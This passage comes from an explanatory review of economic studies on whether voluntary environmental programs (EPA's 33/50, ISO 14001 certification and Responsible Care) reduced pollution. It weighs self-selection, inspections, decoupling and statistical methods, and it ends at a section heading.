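Before the program, participants' releases fell about 7 percentage points a year faster than other companies'. During the program, both groups cut releases faster than before, but non-participants sped up slightly more, so the difference shrank to about 6 points. If participants would have kept their earlier lead anyway, these totals give no evidence that the program helped. But two years is a short period to judge a trend. Companies also tend to make the cheapest cuts first, so participants' progress might have slowed without the program.

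The EPA's comparison between chemicals is more favourable to the program, because the 17 target chemicals had fallen only slightly faster than the others before 1991. But the law caused some of the later difference. Two of the 17, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned their production from January 1996 under the Montreal Protocol treaty. 1,1,1-trichloroethane alone accounted for about a fifth of the total reduction. Without these two chemicals, the fall from 1990 to 1995 was 40% instead of 47%, still well above the 25% for other chemicals.

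Releases of the remaining 15 chemicals may also have fallen because of regulation. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, note that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act classified the target chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, and that companies expected compulsory controls on them from 2000. A company with an old solvent line therefore had a reason to replace it early, whether or not it joined the program. In the year after the program ended, releases of the target chemicals fell by another 11%, while releases of other chemicals barely changed. The EPA listed this among the program's key findings. It could mean that participants had acquired lasting habits, or that something other than the program had been reducing these releases all along.

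### Who joined

Arora and Cason published papers in 1995 and 1996 on companies' decisions to join. According to later authors' summaries, larger companies and heavier polluters were more likely to join, and so were companies in close contact with consumers, which might hope to win customers by looking green.

Later studies agreed with the earlier findings about company size, but not that selling to consumers made companies more likely to join. Innes and Sam compared 165 manufacturers that joined in 1991 with 160 that did not, and found no sign that green marketing led companies to join. About 66% of the participants and 63% of the others made final goods. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found in *Sensitivity Analysis*, a supplement to their main paper, that makers of final goods were slightly less likely to join than similar companies. The list of participants was hard to find, which makes these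 results easier to believe.

The average participant in Innes and Sam's sample released almost eight times as much toxicity-weighted pollution as the average non-participant, but it also employed almost seven times as many people. Average pollution divided by average employment was only about 12% higher for participants, and even that difference could reflect their industries, because more of them made chemicals. The difference per employee is much weaker evidence of adverse selection than the difference in total pollution. King and Lenox found a clearer difference between members and non-members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, after adjusting for size and industry.

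The EPA's recruiting also influenced who joined. It invited the biggest emitters first and followed up with them most, and 64% of them joined, compared with less than 14% of the other companies it contacted. Critics of the program noticed that participants had often made large cuts before it began and seemed to have joined to collect the credit. The EPA's recruiting may explain this pattern, since big companies had more pounds to cut and were also the ones the EPA pursued. In one of the Vidovic and Khanna models, companies with larger earlier cuts were more likely to join, but the relationship almost disappeared once the model controlled for which companies the EPA had invited first.

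Before the program began, participants were cutting their releases faster than non-participants in one sample and more slowly in another. In the EPA's totals, participants cut releases by 20% from 1988 to 1990 and non-participants by 7%. Among the manufacturers Innes and Sam studied, participants cut their toxicity-weighted releases by 18.5% and non-participants by 35.5%.

### Whether joining reduced releases

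Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies. They estimated what made a company likely to join and used this to correct for self-selection when comparing releases. They found that participation significantly reduced releases of the target chemicals between 1989 and 1993.

Vidovic and Khanna challenged this result in 2007, using 1991 to 1995 data on companies from a wider range of industries. The effect disappeared when they gave each year its own constant and controlled for the cuts each company had made before the program. The yearly constants matter because companies could participate only in the later years, when everybody's releases were lower.

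In 2006, Gamper-Rabindran examined what kind of reductions the program was counting. She left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted the other 15 by toxicity, and compared plants' releases before and after the program by industry and by destination, such as air or water. Bi and Khanna report that she found significant reductions in some industries and destinations but not in others, whereas Vidovic and Khanna list her among those who found the program ineffective. Both descriptions could be fair, since a program can work in a few industries without having a clear effect overall.

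She also pointed out that plants may have reduced their releases by recycling more, although the program was meant to encourage them to produce less waste. The EPA did not count chemicals that a plant sent away to be recycled or burned for energy. A paint factory that captured its toluene vapour and shipped it to a recycler would therefore show a large reduction while using as much toluene as before. The neighbours would still breathe cleaner air, but the change would fall short of the program's aim.

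The EPA's totals show little sign that plants shifted pollution from the air to the other destinations the agency counted. From 1990 to 1995, releases to the air fell by about half, transfers to off-site treatment by a third, and off-site disposal by almost half. The totals hide differences between chemicals, however. Cadmium releases rose by 30% from 1988 to 1995, but this made no difference to meeting the target because plants released far more pounds of solvents.

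A later study by Innes and Sam again found that participation reduced pollution. They followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995, weighted releases by toxicity, gave each year its own constant, and corrected for self-selection. Since they still found an effect, year constants alone cannot explain why the studies disagree. In the raw data, the average participant cut its releases by 50% between 1991 and 1995, and the average non-participant by 34%. Sam, Khanna and Innes reached the same conclusion in another study, after accounting for other voluntary measures that companies had adopted.

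### Plants that signed up and plants that did not

The EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. The firm Hampshire Research had kept a record of which plants made their own commitments, and two pairs of economists used that record to see whether those plants did better.

Bi and Khanna found that participating companies owned more than 5,800 plants, of which only 1,033 had signed up. Earlier studies that treated every plant of a participating company as a participant had therefore counted more than five times as many plants as had signed up. In their 2008 conference draft, they analyzed 12,463 plants and estimated that releases fell faster at plants that had signed up, by roughly 35% a year (0.35 on a logarithmic scale). When they counted every plant of a participating company instead, the difference shrank to 0.06 on the same scale.

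Dilution would produce almost exactly this drop. If only the plants that signed up improved, and they made up 18% of the plants counted as participants, the average effect would be 0.35 × 0.18 ≈ 0.06. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012), also reports a significant effect that weakens with company-level data.

However, an effect of 0.35 a year is hard to believe. By the formula that Bi and Khanna apply to the smaller estimate, it would leave a plant's releases 83% lower after five years than they would otherwise have been. In their worked example the effect is smaller, and releases are about half what they would have been (19,000 pounds instead of 39,000). In a similar set of plants that Vidovic and Khanna assembled, releases fell from 1991 to 1995 by 51% at plants that signed up and by 39% at the rest. Relative to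 1991 levels, releases at the plants that signed up were therefore only about 20% lower than at the rest. Most of the estimated effect thus comes from the statistical model.

Using plant records also creates a new self-selection problem. A company about to replace the equipment at one plant could enroll that plant and leave out the others. Bi and Khanna used instrumental variables to address the possibility that companies chose plants for reasons that do not appear in the data. They also found that the reductions came from plants that joined in 1991, while later joiners did no better than nonparticipants. The early joiners may have been more committed, or they may already have been making cuts.

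Vidovic and Khanna used the same record but compared plants only within participating companies. Their main sample had 2,034 plants from 197 companies, and only 126 had signed up. They reasoned that the public would credit the parent company, so a plant gained nothing extra by making its own commitment. Any improvement at these plants would then be evidence that a program can work without rewards.

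| Main estimate | Effect on log releases (standard error) | Same effect in percent |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for inspections or enforcement | −0.563 (0.418) | −43% |
| Adjusted for enforcement actions | −0.535 (0.400) | −41% |
| Adjusted for inspections | −0.836 (0.420) | −57% |

Only the last of these estimates is statistically significant. Vidovic and Khanna's conclusion that participation was not associated with lower releases is firmer than the numbers justify. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from a 75% fall to a 29% rise. With so few participating plants, the study could have missed a large benefit.

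Vidovic and Khanna's comparison may also hide an effect of the program. When a company promised to cut its total releases but none of its plants signed up, some of those plants still had to make the cuts. They acknowledge this, yet they count these plants as non-participants. If the company's promise worked, it improved plants in the comparison group, which shrank the measured difference between them and the plants that signed up.

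As a check, they repeated the analysis with 8,583 plants, including those of companies that had stayed out, and again found no significant effect. When they applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, the plants that signed up appeared to have increased their releases, although this result was significant only at the 10% level.

### Inspections of participants

In 1992 the EPA declared the program "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would get neither extra scrutiny for staying out nor relief for joining. Innes and Sam suspected that government inspectors went easier on participants anyway. If so, companies might have joined to get fewer or milder inspections.

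The companies that joined had more to gain from the program. In 1989 and 1990, inspectors visited the average participant's plants 13 times, compared with fewer than three times for the average non-participant. Much of this difference was due to company size, but the pattern remained after Innes and Sam adjusted for the number of employees, past releases and other traits. A company that had faced an enforcement action in those years was 12 percentage points more likely to join, in a sample where about half the companies joined.

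They then looked at what happened to inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act. The table shows how often a plant had at least one in a given year.

| | Participants' plants | Other plants |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected, 1989–91 | 32.3% | 25.4% |
| Inspected, 1992–95 | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action, 1989–91 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Enforcement action, 1992–95 | 7.5% | 10.6% |

Inspections became slightly less common at participants' plants and more common at other plants. The difference is about 5 percentage points and is barely statistically significant, in a test that treats each year at the same plant as an independent observation. The difference for enforcement actions is not significant. The average number of inspections per plant, counting repeat visits, rose equally in both groups. Innes and Sam suggest that inspectors were paying more attention to large companies in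 those years, so visits to participants would have risen more without the program. After allowing for such factors, they conclude that participants did receive relief.

Another explanation is that participants joined after unusually heavy scrutiny, which would probably have eased anyway. A plant that inspectors visited in 1990 because of a leak might not need a visit in 1993. Innes and Sam tested for unrecorded differences that might affect both joining and inspections, and found no statistical evidence of them. That makes their conclusion more credible but doesn't rule out this explanation.

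If they are right, companies had a private reason to join even though the EPA offered no official one, so the program was not the example of volunteering without rewards that Vidovic and Khanna wanted to study. The relief was good for the public if participants reduced their pollution, because inspectors could then spend their time on worse plants. Otherwise, the program reduced oversight of some of the country's largest polluters in return for a promise to pollute less that they did not keep.

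Companies probably had other motives besides relief. Innes and Sam found that companies were more likely to join if they operated in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and took this as a sign that companies wanted to head off stricter laws. But in the Vidovic and Khanna supplement, companies in such states were less likely to join.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Sample | Who counted as a participant | Result |
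|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical companies, 1989–93 | Companies | Reduction |
| Gamper-Rabindran | Plants, 15 of the 17 chemicals | Every plant of a participating company | Varied by industry and destination |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2007 | Companies in several industries, 1991–95 | Companies | No effect |
| Innes and Sam | 319 manufacturers, 1989–95 | Companies | Reduction |
| Vidovic and Khanna | 2,034 plants of participating companies, 1991–95 | Plants that signed up | No significant effect in two of three main estimates |
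| Bi and Khanna | 12,463 plants, 1991–95 | Plants that signed up | Reduction |

Neither the ozone-depleting chemicals nor toxicity weights explain why the studies disagree. Bi and Khanna also found an effect for the 15 chemicals that do not deplete ozone. Innes and Sam found a reduction when they used toxicity weights, but when Vidovic and Khanna repeated their three main estimates with toxicity weights in 2011, none was significant.

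The choice of non-participants matters more. Economists who need financial data can usually study only companies listed on the stock market. Among the 368 listed companies that Vidovic and Khanna studied, participants cut their releases by 42% between 1991 and 1995 and non-participants by 44%. Among all the companies in the EPA's data, the figures were 42% and 30%, because unlisted non-participants cut their releases much less than listed ones. The 171 listed non-participants may be a fairer comparison, since they resemble most of the big participants, or they may be unusual. Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge that their sample may not be representative, which is why they also analyzed the larger one.

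The studies also make different assumptions to correct for self-selection. Vidovic and Khanna assumed that a plant's cuts between 1988 and 1990 affected its later releases only by making it more or less likely to join. This is doubtful, because a plant that cut early might have a keen manager who would have kept cutting anyway, or might have run out of easy cuts. Their statistical tests did not reject the assumption, but Bi and Khanna tested a similar one on their own data and rejected it.

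Bi and Khanna instead used as instruments each plant's releases in 1988 and 1989 and the date the EPA invited its parent company. These instruments passed their statistical tests, but heavy polluters may cut releases faster even without a program, as King and Lenox found in the chemical industry. If so, the estimated effect of signing up would include reductions that dirty plants would have made anyway.

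All six studies also share a limitation, because companies outside the program could benefit from it. The EPA set up a clearinghouse of techniques for preventing pollution and opened it to every company. If a manager at a company that hadn't joined learned there how to replace a solvent, the resulting cut in pollution would make the program look less effective in any comparison of participants with outsiders.

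## ISO 14001 since 1996: who certified and what certification changed

A site can call itself ISO 14001 certified only after an outside auditor confirms that it meets the standard. Outside checks were optional in Responsible Care during the 1990s, and 33/50 had none. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Geneva-based body of national standards institutes, launched ISO 14001 in October 1996. By 2001 the standard covered more than 36,000 facilities, including 1,645 in the United States (Potoski and Prakash 2005, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*). By the end of 2007 it covered more than 150,000 in 148 countries, according to ISO's own survey (cited in Blackman 2011, *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*).

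ISO published a new edition in 2026, and ESG News' *ISO Sets New Global Standard for Environmental Performance* puts the current number of certified organizations at more than 670,000. The new edition puts more emphasis on measurable outcomes, but the research so far covers firms certified under earlier editions.

### What the auditor checks

To have its management system certified, a plant has to write a policy, set objectives, plan how to reach them, assign responsibilities, train its staff, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. ISO later used the same approach for AI management systems, in ISO/IEC 42001.

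Suppose a furniture factory decides that lacquer fumes are its worst environmental problem and sets a target of cutting them by 10% in two years. It puts a manager in charge, trains the spray-booth workers and measures the fumes. If they fall by only 3%, the factory has to find out why and respond, but it does not lose its certificate just for missing the target. The factory can choose its own target because ISO 14001 requires continual improvement rather than fixed discharge limits, as the Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) explains.

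A certificate does not prove that a plant obeys the law. Blackman calls compliance with local environmental rules a "supposed requirement" and notes that auditors apply it more strictly in some places than in others. Potoski and Prakash say a firm has to commit to complying but can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved.

A firm may assess itself and declare that it meets the standard, but ISO strongly encourages an outside audit, which is required for a certificate. The firm hires an accredited auditor to examine each site's procedures and records. Certificates last three years, with yearly audits in between. Because the firm pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to be too strict. *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) cites accounting scandals as a reminder that outside certification does not guarantee honesty.

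Any firm can apply, however bad its record, and Potoski and Prakash found no apparent mechanism for penalizing certified firms that fall short. But certification costs far more than signing the Responsible Care principles did, which might deter firms that only want a logo. Potoski and Prakash cite estimates of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility to set up and audit a system, and an EPA official told them that large facilities spent about $1 million on average.

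Auditors may also uncover violations that regulators could punish. Roughly 25 American states protect companies that promptly disclose and correct violations found in audits. Potoski and Prakash found no sign that firms were more likely to certify in those states, as they should have been if the risk of punishment kept firms away.

### Buyers who cannot see inside the plant

A plant can run a management system without telling anyone, so King and colleagues treated having a system and certifying it as separate decisions. They reasoned that a certificate is most useful to a plant whose customers are far away or in another country and so cannot easily check on it. They also expected it to be useful where buyer and supplier are tied together, for example by common ownership, because a supplier that does not fear losing the customer has less reason to make an effort.

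They studied 7,899 American factories that report to the TRI, about 7% of which had certified by 2002. The table uses their coefficients to show how a factory's chance of certifying would change from that 7% if one characteristic changed. In the first four rows, the characteristic changes by one standard deviation.

| Characteristic in 1995 | Coefficient (standard error) | New chance of certifying |
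|---|---|---|
| Greater distance to buyers | 0.06 (0.02) | 8.1% |
| More sales abroad by its industry | 0.12 (0.04) | 8.3% |
| More toxic waste than similar plants | 0.10 (0.02) | 8.4% |
| More employees | 0.19 (0.03) | 9.7% |
| Has a management system | 0.15 (0.05) | 9.2% |
| Supplies car makers | 0.85 (0.14) | 27% |

Foreign sales and distance from customers mattered only a little. King and colleagues did not know who each factory's customers were, so they used the distance to the nearest plant in the industry that bought the most from the factory's own industry. This rough measure probably understates how much distance mattered. Supplying car makers had a much larger effect, which is easier to explain because Ford, General Motors and Toyota had all announced that they would give preference to certified suppliers.

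Having distant or foreign buyers made no significant difference to whether a factory had a management system in the first place, and suppliers tied to their buyers were somewhat less likely to have one. Strict state regulation made a factory more likely to have a system, but not more likely to certify it. King and colleagues suggest that regulators can see for themselves whether a plant manages its pollution, while a car maker several states away needs a certificate.

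Plants owned by Responsible Care members were more likely than other plants to have an environmental management system, but no more likely to certify it. In industries with many Responsible Care members, plants were less likely to certify, perhaps because the program already gave customers some of the same reassurance.

Delmas and Toffel (2008) also note that firms often adopt ISO 14001 because customers ask for it or because the firms expect them to. Whether certification pays is less certain. *Do Environmental Certifications Pay?* (Citterio, 2025), a systematic review of the financial effects, describes the evidence on how and when certifications pay off as "highly fragmented".

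### Whether cleaner plants certify

Some members of the committee that wrote ISO 14001 told Congress that it would distinguish companies committed to environmental excellence from those doing the bare minimum. Economists call this signalling, and the usual example is a college diploma. Even if college taught nothing, a diploma could identify able workers if they found the course easier than others did and employers paid graduates enough to make it worthwhile only for the able. A certificate could identify clean plants in the same way if it cost them less to obtain than it cost dirtier plants.

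King and colleagues, by contrast, found that certified factories generated more toxic waste than others of the same size and industry. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, close to the 0.22 points that separated Responsible Care members from other chemical firms in King and Lenox's earlier study. Among factories that already had a management system, the dirtier ones were also more likely to certify, possibly because they had more need to tell customers that they were trying to improve.

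They conclude that a useful standard may be a poor signal of which plants perform well. If its practices help a plant run better, weak performers have the most to gain from adopting them. Their customers may also press them hardest to do so, because weak performers can improve most easily. But once they join, the certificate no longer identifies the strong performers.

Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. They estimate that an average facility had a 2.2% chance of certifying. Their coefficients imply a chance of about 3.8% for a facility with toxicity-weighted emissions one standard deviation higher but the same number of employees and in the same industry.

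Facilities with a mixed record of complying with air pollution law were the most likely to certify. A facility that had complied throughout 1995 and 1996 had about a 2.1% chance of certifying, compared with 4.8% for one that had been out of compliance for nearly half that time and 1.5% for one that had never complied. Potoski and Prakash suggest that facilities in the middle had the most to gain. Those that always complied may already have had a good reputation, and those that never did may have found certification too expensive.

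Toffel disagrees in *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*. He studied thousands of American factories and found evidence that the standard attracted companies with better environmental performance than others, but he warns that the size and significance of his results varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of performance.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. King and colleagues counted all the toxic waste a factory reported generating, so a factory that made a lot of waste but treated most of it would have scored badly even if little reached the air or water. The results also depend on which plants are compared. A project report published by the EPA found that certified plants performed poorly for their industry but better than the other plants their company owned. For example, if a company's three plants all generate more waste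 than the industry average and it certifies the best of them, that plant will look dirty compared with its competitors but clean compared with the company's other two plants.

### Fined plants in Mexico

Blackman studied 80,611 Mexican plants and other businesses, 298 of which obtained certificates between 1999 and 2009. He left out state-owned oil and electricity facilities, which held many of the country's certificates. Mexico's federal environmental enforcement agency had fined 34% of the certified plants at some point since 1992, compared with 2% of the others.

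That comparison overstates the link between fines and certification, because large plants were more likely both to certify and to be inspected, and some of the fines came after certification. Blackman estimated each uncertified plant's chance of certifying in a given year, adjusting for size, industry, location and foreign trade. A fine in the previous three years roughly doubled that chance. Older fines had no significant effect.

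He argues that this timing suggests the fines caused plants to certify. If fines and certification merely reflected some lasting trait, such as a complicated factory, an old fine should predict certification as well as a recent one. The argument is good, but it doesn't rule out temporary causes. For example, an expanding plant might have broken a permit rule and, around the same time, sought a certificate for its new foreign customers.

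Blackman and Guerrero's *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?*, an earlier study of about 59,000 facilities, also found that recently fined plants were more likely to certify. Blackman found the same in his later study when he looked only at the 2,278 large manufacturers that the agency's inspectors targeted.

Foreign trade had at least as strong an effect. Exporters were 1.9 times as likely to certify as similar plants that did not export. The ratio was 2.6 for importers and 3.2 for maquiladoras, the mostly foreign-owned assembly plants near the bottom of many supply chains. As in the United States, plants seem to have certified partly to reassure distant customers.

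### Effects in the United States

Potoski and Prakash tested whether certified facilities spent less time breaking air pollution law. The average facility in their sample was out of compliance for 11.4% of 2000 and 2001, or 2.7 months out of 24. After correcting for self-selection, they estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or 1.8 months. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a week to three and a half months, so the reduction could be large or very small.

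Their correction for self-selection assumes that a facility's past emissions affected its compliance only by making it more or less likely to certify. They argue that the law mostly regulates pollution-control equipment and record-keeping, not the amount a facility emits. But a facility with high emissions probably has more equipment that can break down. They report that the result also holds when emissions are allowed to affect compliance directly, but the correction then relies on the shape of the statistical model, which is harder to defend.

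The timing is also imprecise. Potoski and Prakash counted a facility that certified in late 2001 as certified, even though most of the months in which they measured its compliance came before that. All nine regulators they interviewed took certification as a sign of some commitment to the environment. If inspectors gave certified facilities the benefit of the doubt, the facilities' records would improve more than their behaviour.

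Prakash and Potoski also studied pollution at more than 3,000 facilities. According to Blackman's summary, they found that certified facilities cut their emissions by more than uncertified ones. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they conclude that certified facilities on average pollute less and comply better with the law.

King and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the certificate from that of the management system behind it. Plants report to the TRI what they have changed to reduce waste and where the idea came from. If the idea came from a source such as an internal audit or a formal employee suggestion scheme, the researchers counted the plant as having a system. They then estimated how much a plant's performance changed in the following year compared with that of similar plants.

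| | Effect on next year's performance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Having a management system | +0.08 | 0.02 |
| Holding a certificate | +0.06 | 0.03 |

They conclude that management systems improve performance but find no significant evidence that certification does. The finding on certification depends on an unusually strict threshold for significance, the 1% level, which they chose because their sample was large. The estimate for certification is three quarters as large as the estimate for having a system. It is twice its standard error, which puts it at about the conventional 5% threshold. They caution against reading the result as proof that certification has no effect, because most factories had held their certificates for only a short time.

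Their estimate for management systems also has a weakness. They counted a plant as having a system only if it had recently changed something to reduce waste. It is not surprising that such plants improved, and the comparison group included plants with equally good systems but no recent changes to report.

Certifying an existing management system is different from certifying a plant that starts without one. Suppose a car maker demands a certificate, and a parts factory builds its first management system to get it. If the system then reduces waste, the car maker's demand for certification caused the improvement. Under King and colleagues' method, that improvement would count as an effect of the system, not of certification. This may be why they found less improvement from certification than Potoski and Prakash, who did not separate its effect from that of the system.

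Toffel's results are the most favourable to the standard. The factories he studied were already cleaner than others when they adopted it, and he found that adoption led to further improvement.

### Effects in other countries

Blackman compared the fines that Mexican plants received after certifying with those of uncertified plants that had been about equally likely to certify. Certified plants averaged 0.023 fines a year each, or about one every 43 years. He chose the comparison plants in five different ways, and the results ranged from 0.003 fewer fines a year for certified plants to 0.001 more, with no statistically significant difference.

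With so few fines, the study could only have detected a large effect. Blackman calculates that uncertified plants would have needed about 0.033 fines a year for the difference to be significant, which means certification would have had to cut fines by about 30%. Blackman reports 42% because he divides the difference by the certified plants' rate instead of the rate they would have had without certification.

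He also had no data on inspections. If inspectors visited certified plants more often than similar uncertified ones, better compliance might not have led to fewer fines. If they rewarded certified plants with fewer visits, the study would make certification look better than it was.

Studies from richer countries also disagree. Blackman reports that Barla (2007), using detailed data on pulp and paper mills in Quebec, found that certification was associated with increases in some kinds of water pollution. He also cites a Japanese study by Arimura and colleagues in which certified factories reduced their waste and use of natural resources.

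*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compared 66 certified manufacturers in Sweden with 50 uncertified ones over 12 years. It found no statistically significant difference in how fast the two groups improved in any of six areas. Certified firms seemed to do better on energy and waste, and uncertified firms on air emissions, but with so few firms these patterns could easily be due to chance.

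*Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (Darnall and Kim, 2012) used a survey of factories in seven countries, including Germany, Japan and the United States. Factories with a management system were more likely to report reductions in pollution and resource use, but there was little evidence that certified systems did better than complete systems without a certificate. If that is right, a small factory could get the same environmental benefit without paying an auditor. But the factories reported their own progress, and those with a management system may simply have kept better track of it.

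*Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) finds that greater adoption of ISO 14001 is associated with lower energy intensity, lower greenhouse gas emissions and more use of renewable energy. It tries to correct for self-selection by using earlier values of its variables as instruments, but these instruments are doubtful if, for instance, a firm certified as part of a long-planned switch to cleaner energy.

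ESG News also cites research linking a 1% rise in certifications to a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. This correlation doesn't show that certification reduced emissions, because certificates may spread fastest where governments are also tightening climate policy or heavy industry is shrinking.

### Certificates without daily practice

An audit covers only a few days of a plant's year, so a manager could update the training records before the auditor arrives and ignore them for the next eleven months. Researchers call this symbolic adoption, or decoupling, meaning that the certificate no longer reflects what the plant does. Ferrón Vilchez (2016) warns that it could make the standard less reliable by increasing the number of certified firms without necessarily improving what they do.

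King and colleagues tested for decoupling by checking whether certified factories showed signs of a working management system. About 48% of all the factories showed such signs in a typical year, and the study's coefficient implies about 60% for certified ones. The difference is modest, and 60% looks low given that the certificate is supposed to guarantee a working system.

This does not mean that 40% of the certificates had no real practice behind them, because a factory with an excellent system would have shown no sign of it in the data if it made no relevant changes that year. The figures show that certificates had some connection with practice, but they cannot show how many certified factories followed the standard from day to day.

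Decoupling could also explain why the estimated effects are so often small. If half of certified plants follow the standard and cut their pollution by 10%, while the other half only keep up the paperwork, the average effect is 5%, which a study with a few dozen certified plants would probably miss. Blackman attributes the Mexican results to an effect that was limited, temporary or both. A plant that cleaned up for its first audit and then relaxed its efforts would fit that explanation.

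King and colleagues point out that many factories had good management systems before ISO 14001 existed, and that certification gave them a way to prove it. For these factories, the certificate was accurate and useful to customers but changed little about how they operated.

### Why the results vary

| Study | Place and sample | Compared with other plants, those that certified were | Effect of certification |
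|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | US, 7,899 factories | Dirtier | Not significant at the 1% level |
| Potoski and Prakash | US, 3,709 facilities | Dirtier, and often partly out of compliance | Less time out of compliance |
| Toffel | US, thousands of factories | Cleaner | Improvement |
| Blackman | Mexico, 80,611 plants | More often recently fined | No significant change in fines |
| Barla | Quebec pulp and paper mills | | Increases in some water pollution |
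| Swedish study | 116 manufacturers | | No significant difference |

Some of these results can be true together. A management system may help a factory file its reports on time and maintain its filters, which would improve its legal record, without reducing the waste it generates. It may also cut energy use, which saves money, but not water pollution, because reducing that doesn't save money. Each plant chooses its own objectives, so there is no reason to expect all certified plants to improve in the same way.

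The strength of enforcement may also matter. Where inspectors visit often, a manager who learns of a violation through an audit has good reason to fix it quickly. Potoski and Prakash found that American facilities were more likely to certify if they had more inspections or were in states with stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants. In Mexico, enforcement was weak for the average plant but much stronger for the large manufacturers that made up most of Blackman's certified sample. About 23% of large manufacturers were fined during the period, compared with 2% of all plants.

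It is also possible that certification does more where enforcement is weak, because plants there have more room to improve and foreign customers have less reason to trust the law. None of these studies compares countries in a way that could settle this. Comparing Blackman's results from Mexico with Potoski and Prakash's from the United States doesn't settle it either, because the two countries differ in too many other ways, and Blackman counted fines while Potoski and Prakash counted months out of compliance.

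ISO 14001 differs from Responsible Care mainly in whether participants improved. Most of the evidence suggests that it, too, attracted somewhat worse performers, though Toffel's findings are the main exception. But two teams found that certified American facilities did better than they would have without certification, and King and colleagues' estimate leans the same way. The claim that worse performers join voluntary programs and then improve little is only half right for ISO 14001 in the United States. The evidence from Mexico, Quebec and Sweden is closer to that pessimistic view, although the Mexican and Swedish studies could have missed moderate benefits.

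Toffel suggests that independent verification may explain why ISO 14001 succeeded where earlier programs failed. That is plausible, but Responsible Care also cost less to join and came with membership in a trade association, and car makers did not require their suppliers to join it. Any of these differences could have affected who joined and how hard they tried. A better test would be to add outside audits to a program that lacked them, as the American chemical industry did in 2005.

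## Responsible Care after 2000: corrected estimates, accidents and outside audits

King and Lenox could not tell whether Responsible Care had failed or had attracted companies that found pollution hard to cut. Later economists had better data on plant size and new ways to correct for self-selection. They also studied accidents and the outside audits that the association made compulsory from 2005.

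### Pollution after correcting for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that plants owned by Responsible Care members emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so by this estimate joining the program set a plant back roughly four years.

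"Comparable" here means comparable after a correction with instrumental variables. For companies with several plants, the instruments are traits of a plant's sister plants, as in the example of Dow's plants in New Jersey and Louisiana. Single-plant companies have no sister plants, so the instruments for the full sample are whether the firm belonged to the association before the association had a code, and how common membership was in the plant's industry.

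An earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a weaker result. It covered 2,735 plants over the same years and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, using employee counts from the business directory Dun & Bradstreet. The table shows how much higher pollution was at members' plants, on a logarithmic scale where 0.05 means about 5%.

| | All plants (standard error) | Plants of firms with several plants |
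|---|---|---|
| Without correcting for self-selection | 0.24 (0.06) | 0.22 (0.07) |
| Corrected with instruments | 0.05 (0.03) | 0.03 (0.03) |

Before the correction, members' plants appear to pollute about a quarter more than others with similar recorded traits. The correction removes most of that difference, and what remains is not statistically significant. Most of the program's apparent harm therefore arose because companies that had trouble reducing pollution were more likely to be members. This result supports King and Lenox's finding of adverse selection, using a different method.

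The working paper gives a 95% confidence interval from 2% less pollution to 12% more, and concludes that any benefit is tiny at best. But the model also adjusts for each plant's pollution in the previous year, and about nine tenths of any difference carries over from one year to the next. The estimate therefore measures the effect that membership adds each year, and these effects accumulate. An effect of −0.02 a year eventually adds up to −0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −0.2, or about 18% less pollution. An effect of 0.05 a year adds up to 0.5, or about 65% more. These totals are rough because nine tenths is rounded, but they show that the working paper could not rule out a moderately useful program.

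The carry-over also makes the two versions hard to compare. In a variant of the working paper's model that gave each plant its own constant instead of adjusting for the previous year's pollution, the corrected estimate was 0.11, or about 12% more pollution. This was still not statistically significant, but it is fairly close to the 15.9% in the published article. The two versions may therefore differ less in the size of the estimated effect than in its precision.

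### How far to trust the instruments

Of the six kinds of instrument in the working paper, by far the strongest was whether the firm had been a member the year before, which raised an average plant's chance of membership from 1.7% to 91%. Belonging to the association before the code existed raised that chance from 7% to 40%.

The instruments based on sister plants contributed much less. One was the share of those plants' pollution that came under strict federal equipment standards for hazardous air pollutants. A company that has to clean up those plants anyway should find it cheaper to join. The argument about Dow is good in principle, but in the main estimate for firms with several plants, this share had almost no relationship with membership.

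Last year's membership is a poor substitute for random assignment. If a company joined because its old plants were difficult to clean up, they were probably still difficult a year later, so last year's membership reflects the same unobserved problem as this year's. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dropped this instrument, their estimates stayed at 0.05 and 0.03, which is reassuring, but the estimates then relied mainly on whether a firm had been a member before the code.

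That instrument has an advantage, because companies that joined in 1985 could not have done so to display the logo of a program that did not yet exist. But it is nearly the same as membership. Firms that had belonged in 1988 and 1989 owned 89% of the members' plants in the data, but only 5% of the other plants. If companies had originally joined for help with lobbying because their processes were dirty, and the processes stayed dirty, the estimate would still include that difference. The adjustments for size, industry and last year's pollution remove part of the problem, but probably not all of it.

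Statistical tests found the instruments consistent with one another, but this provides little reassurance if they share this flaw. The published article's summary does not list the previous year's membership among the instruments, which may help explain why the article's result is stronger.

### Why members' faster progress did not count in the program's favour

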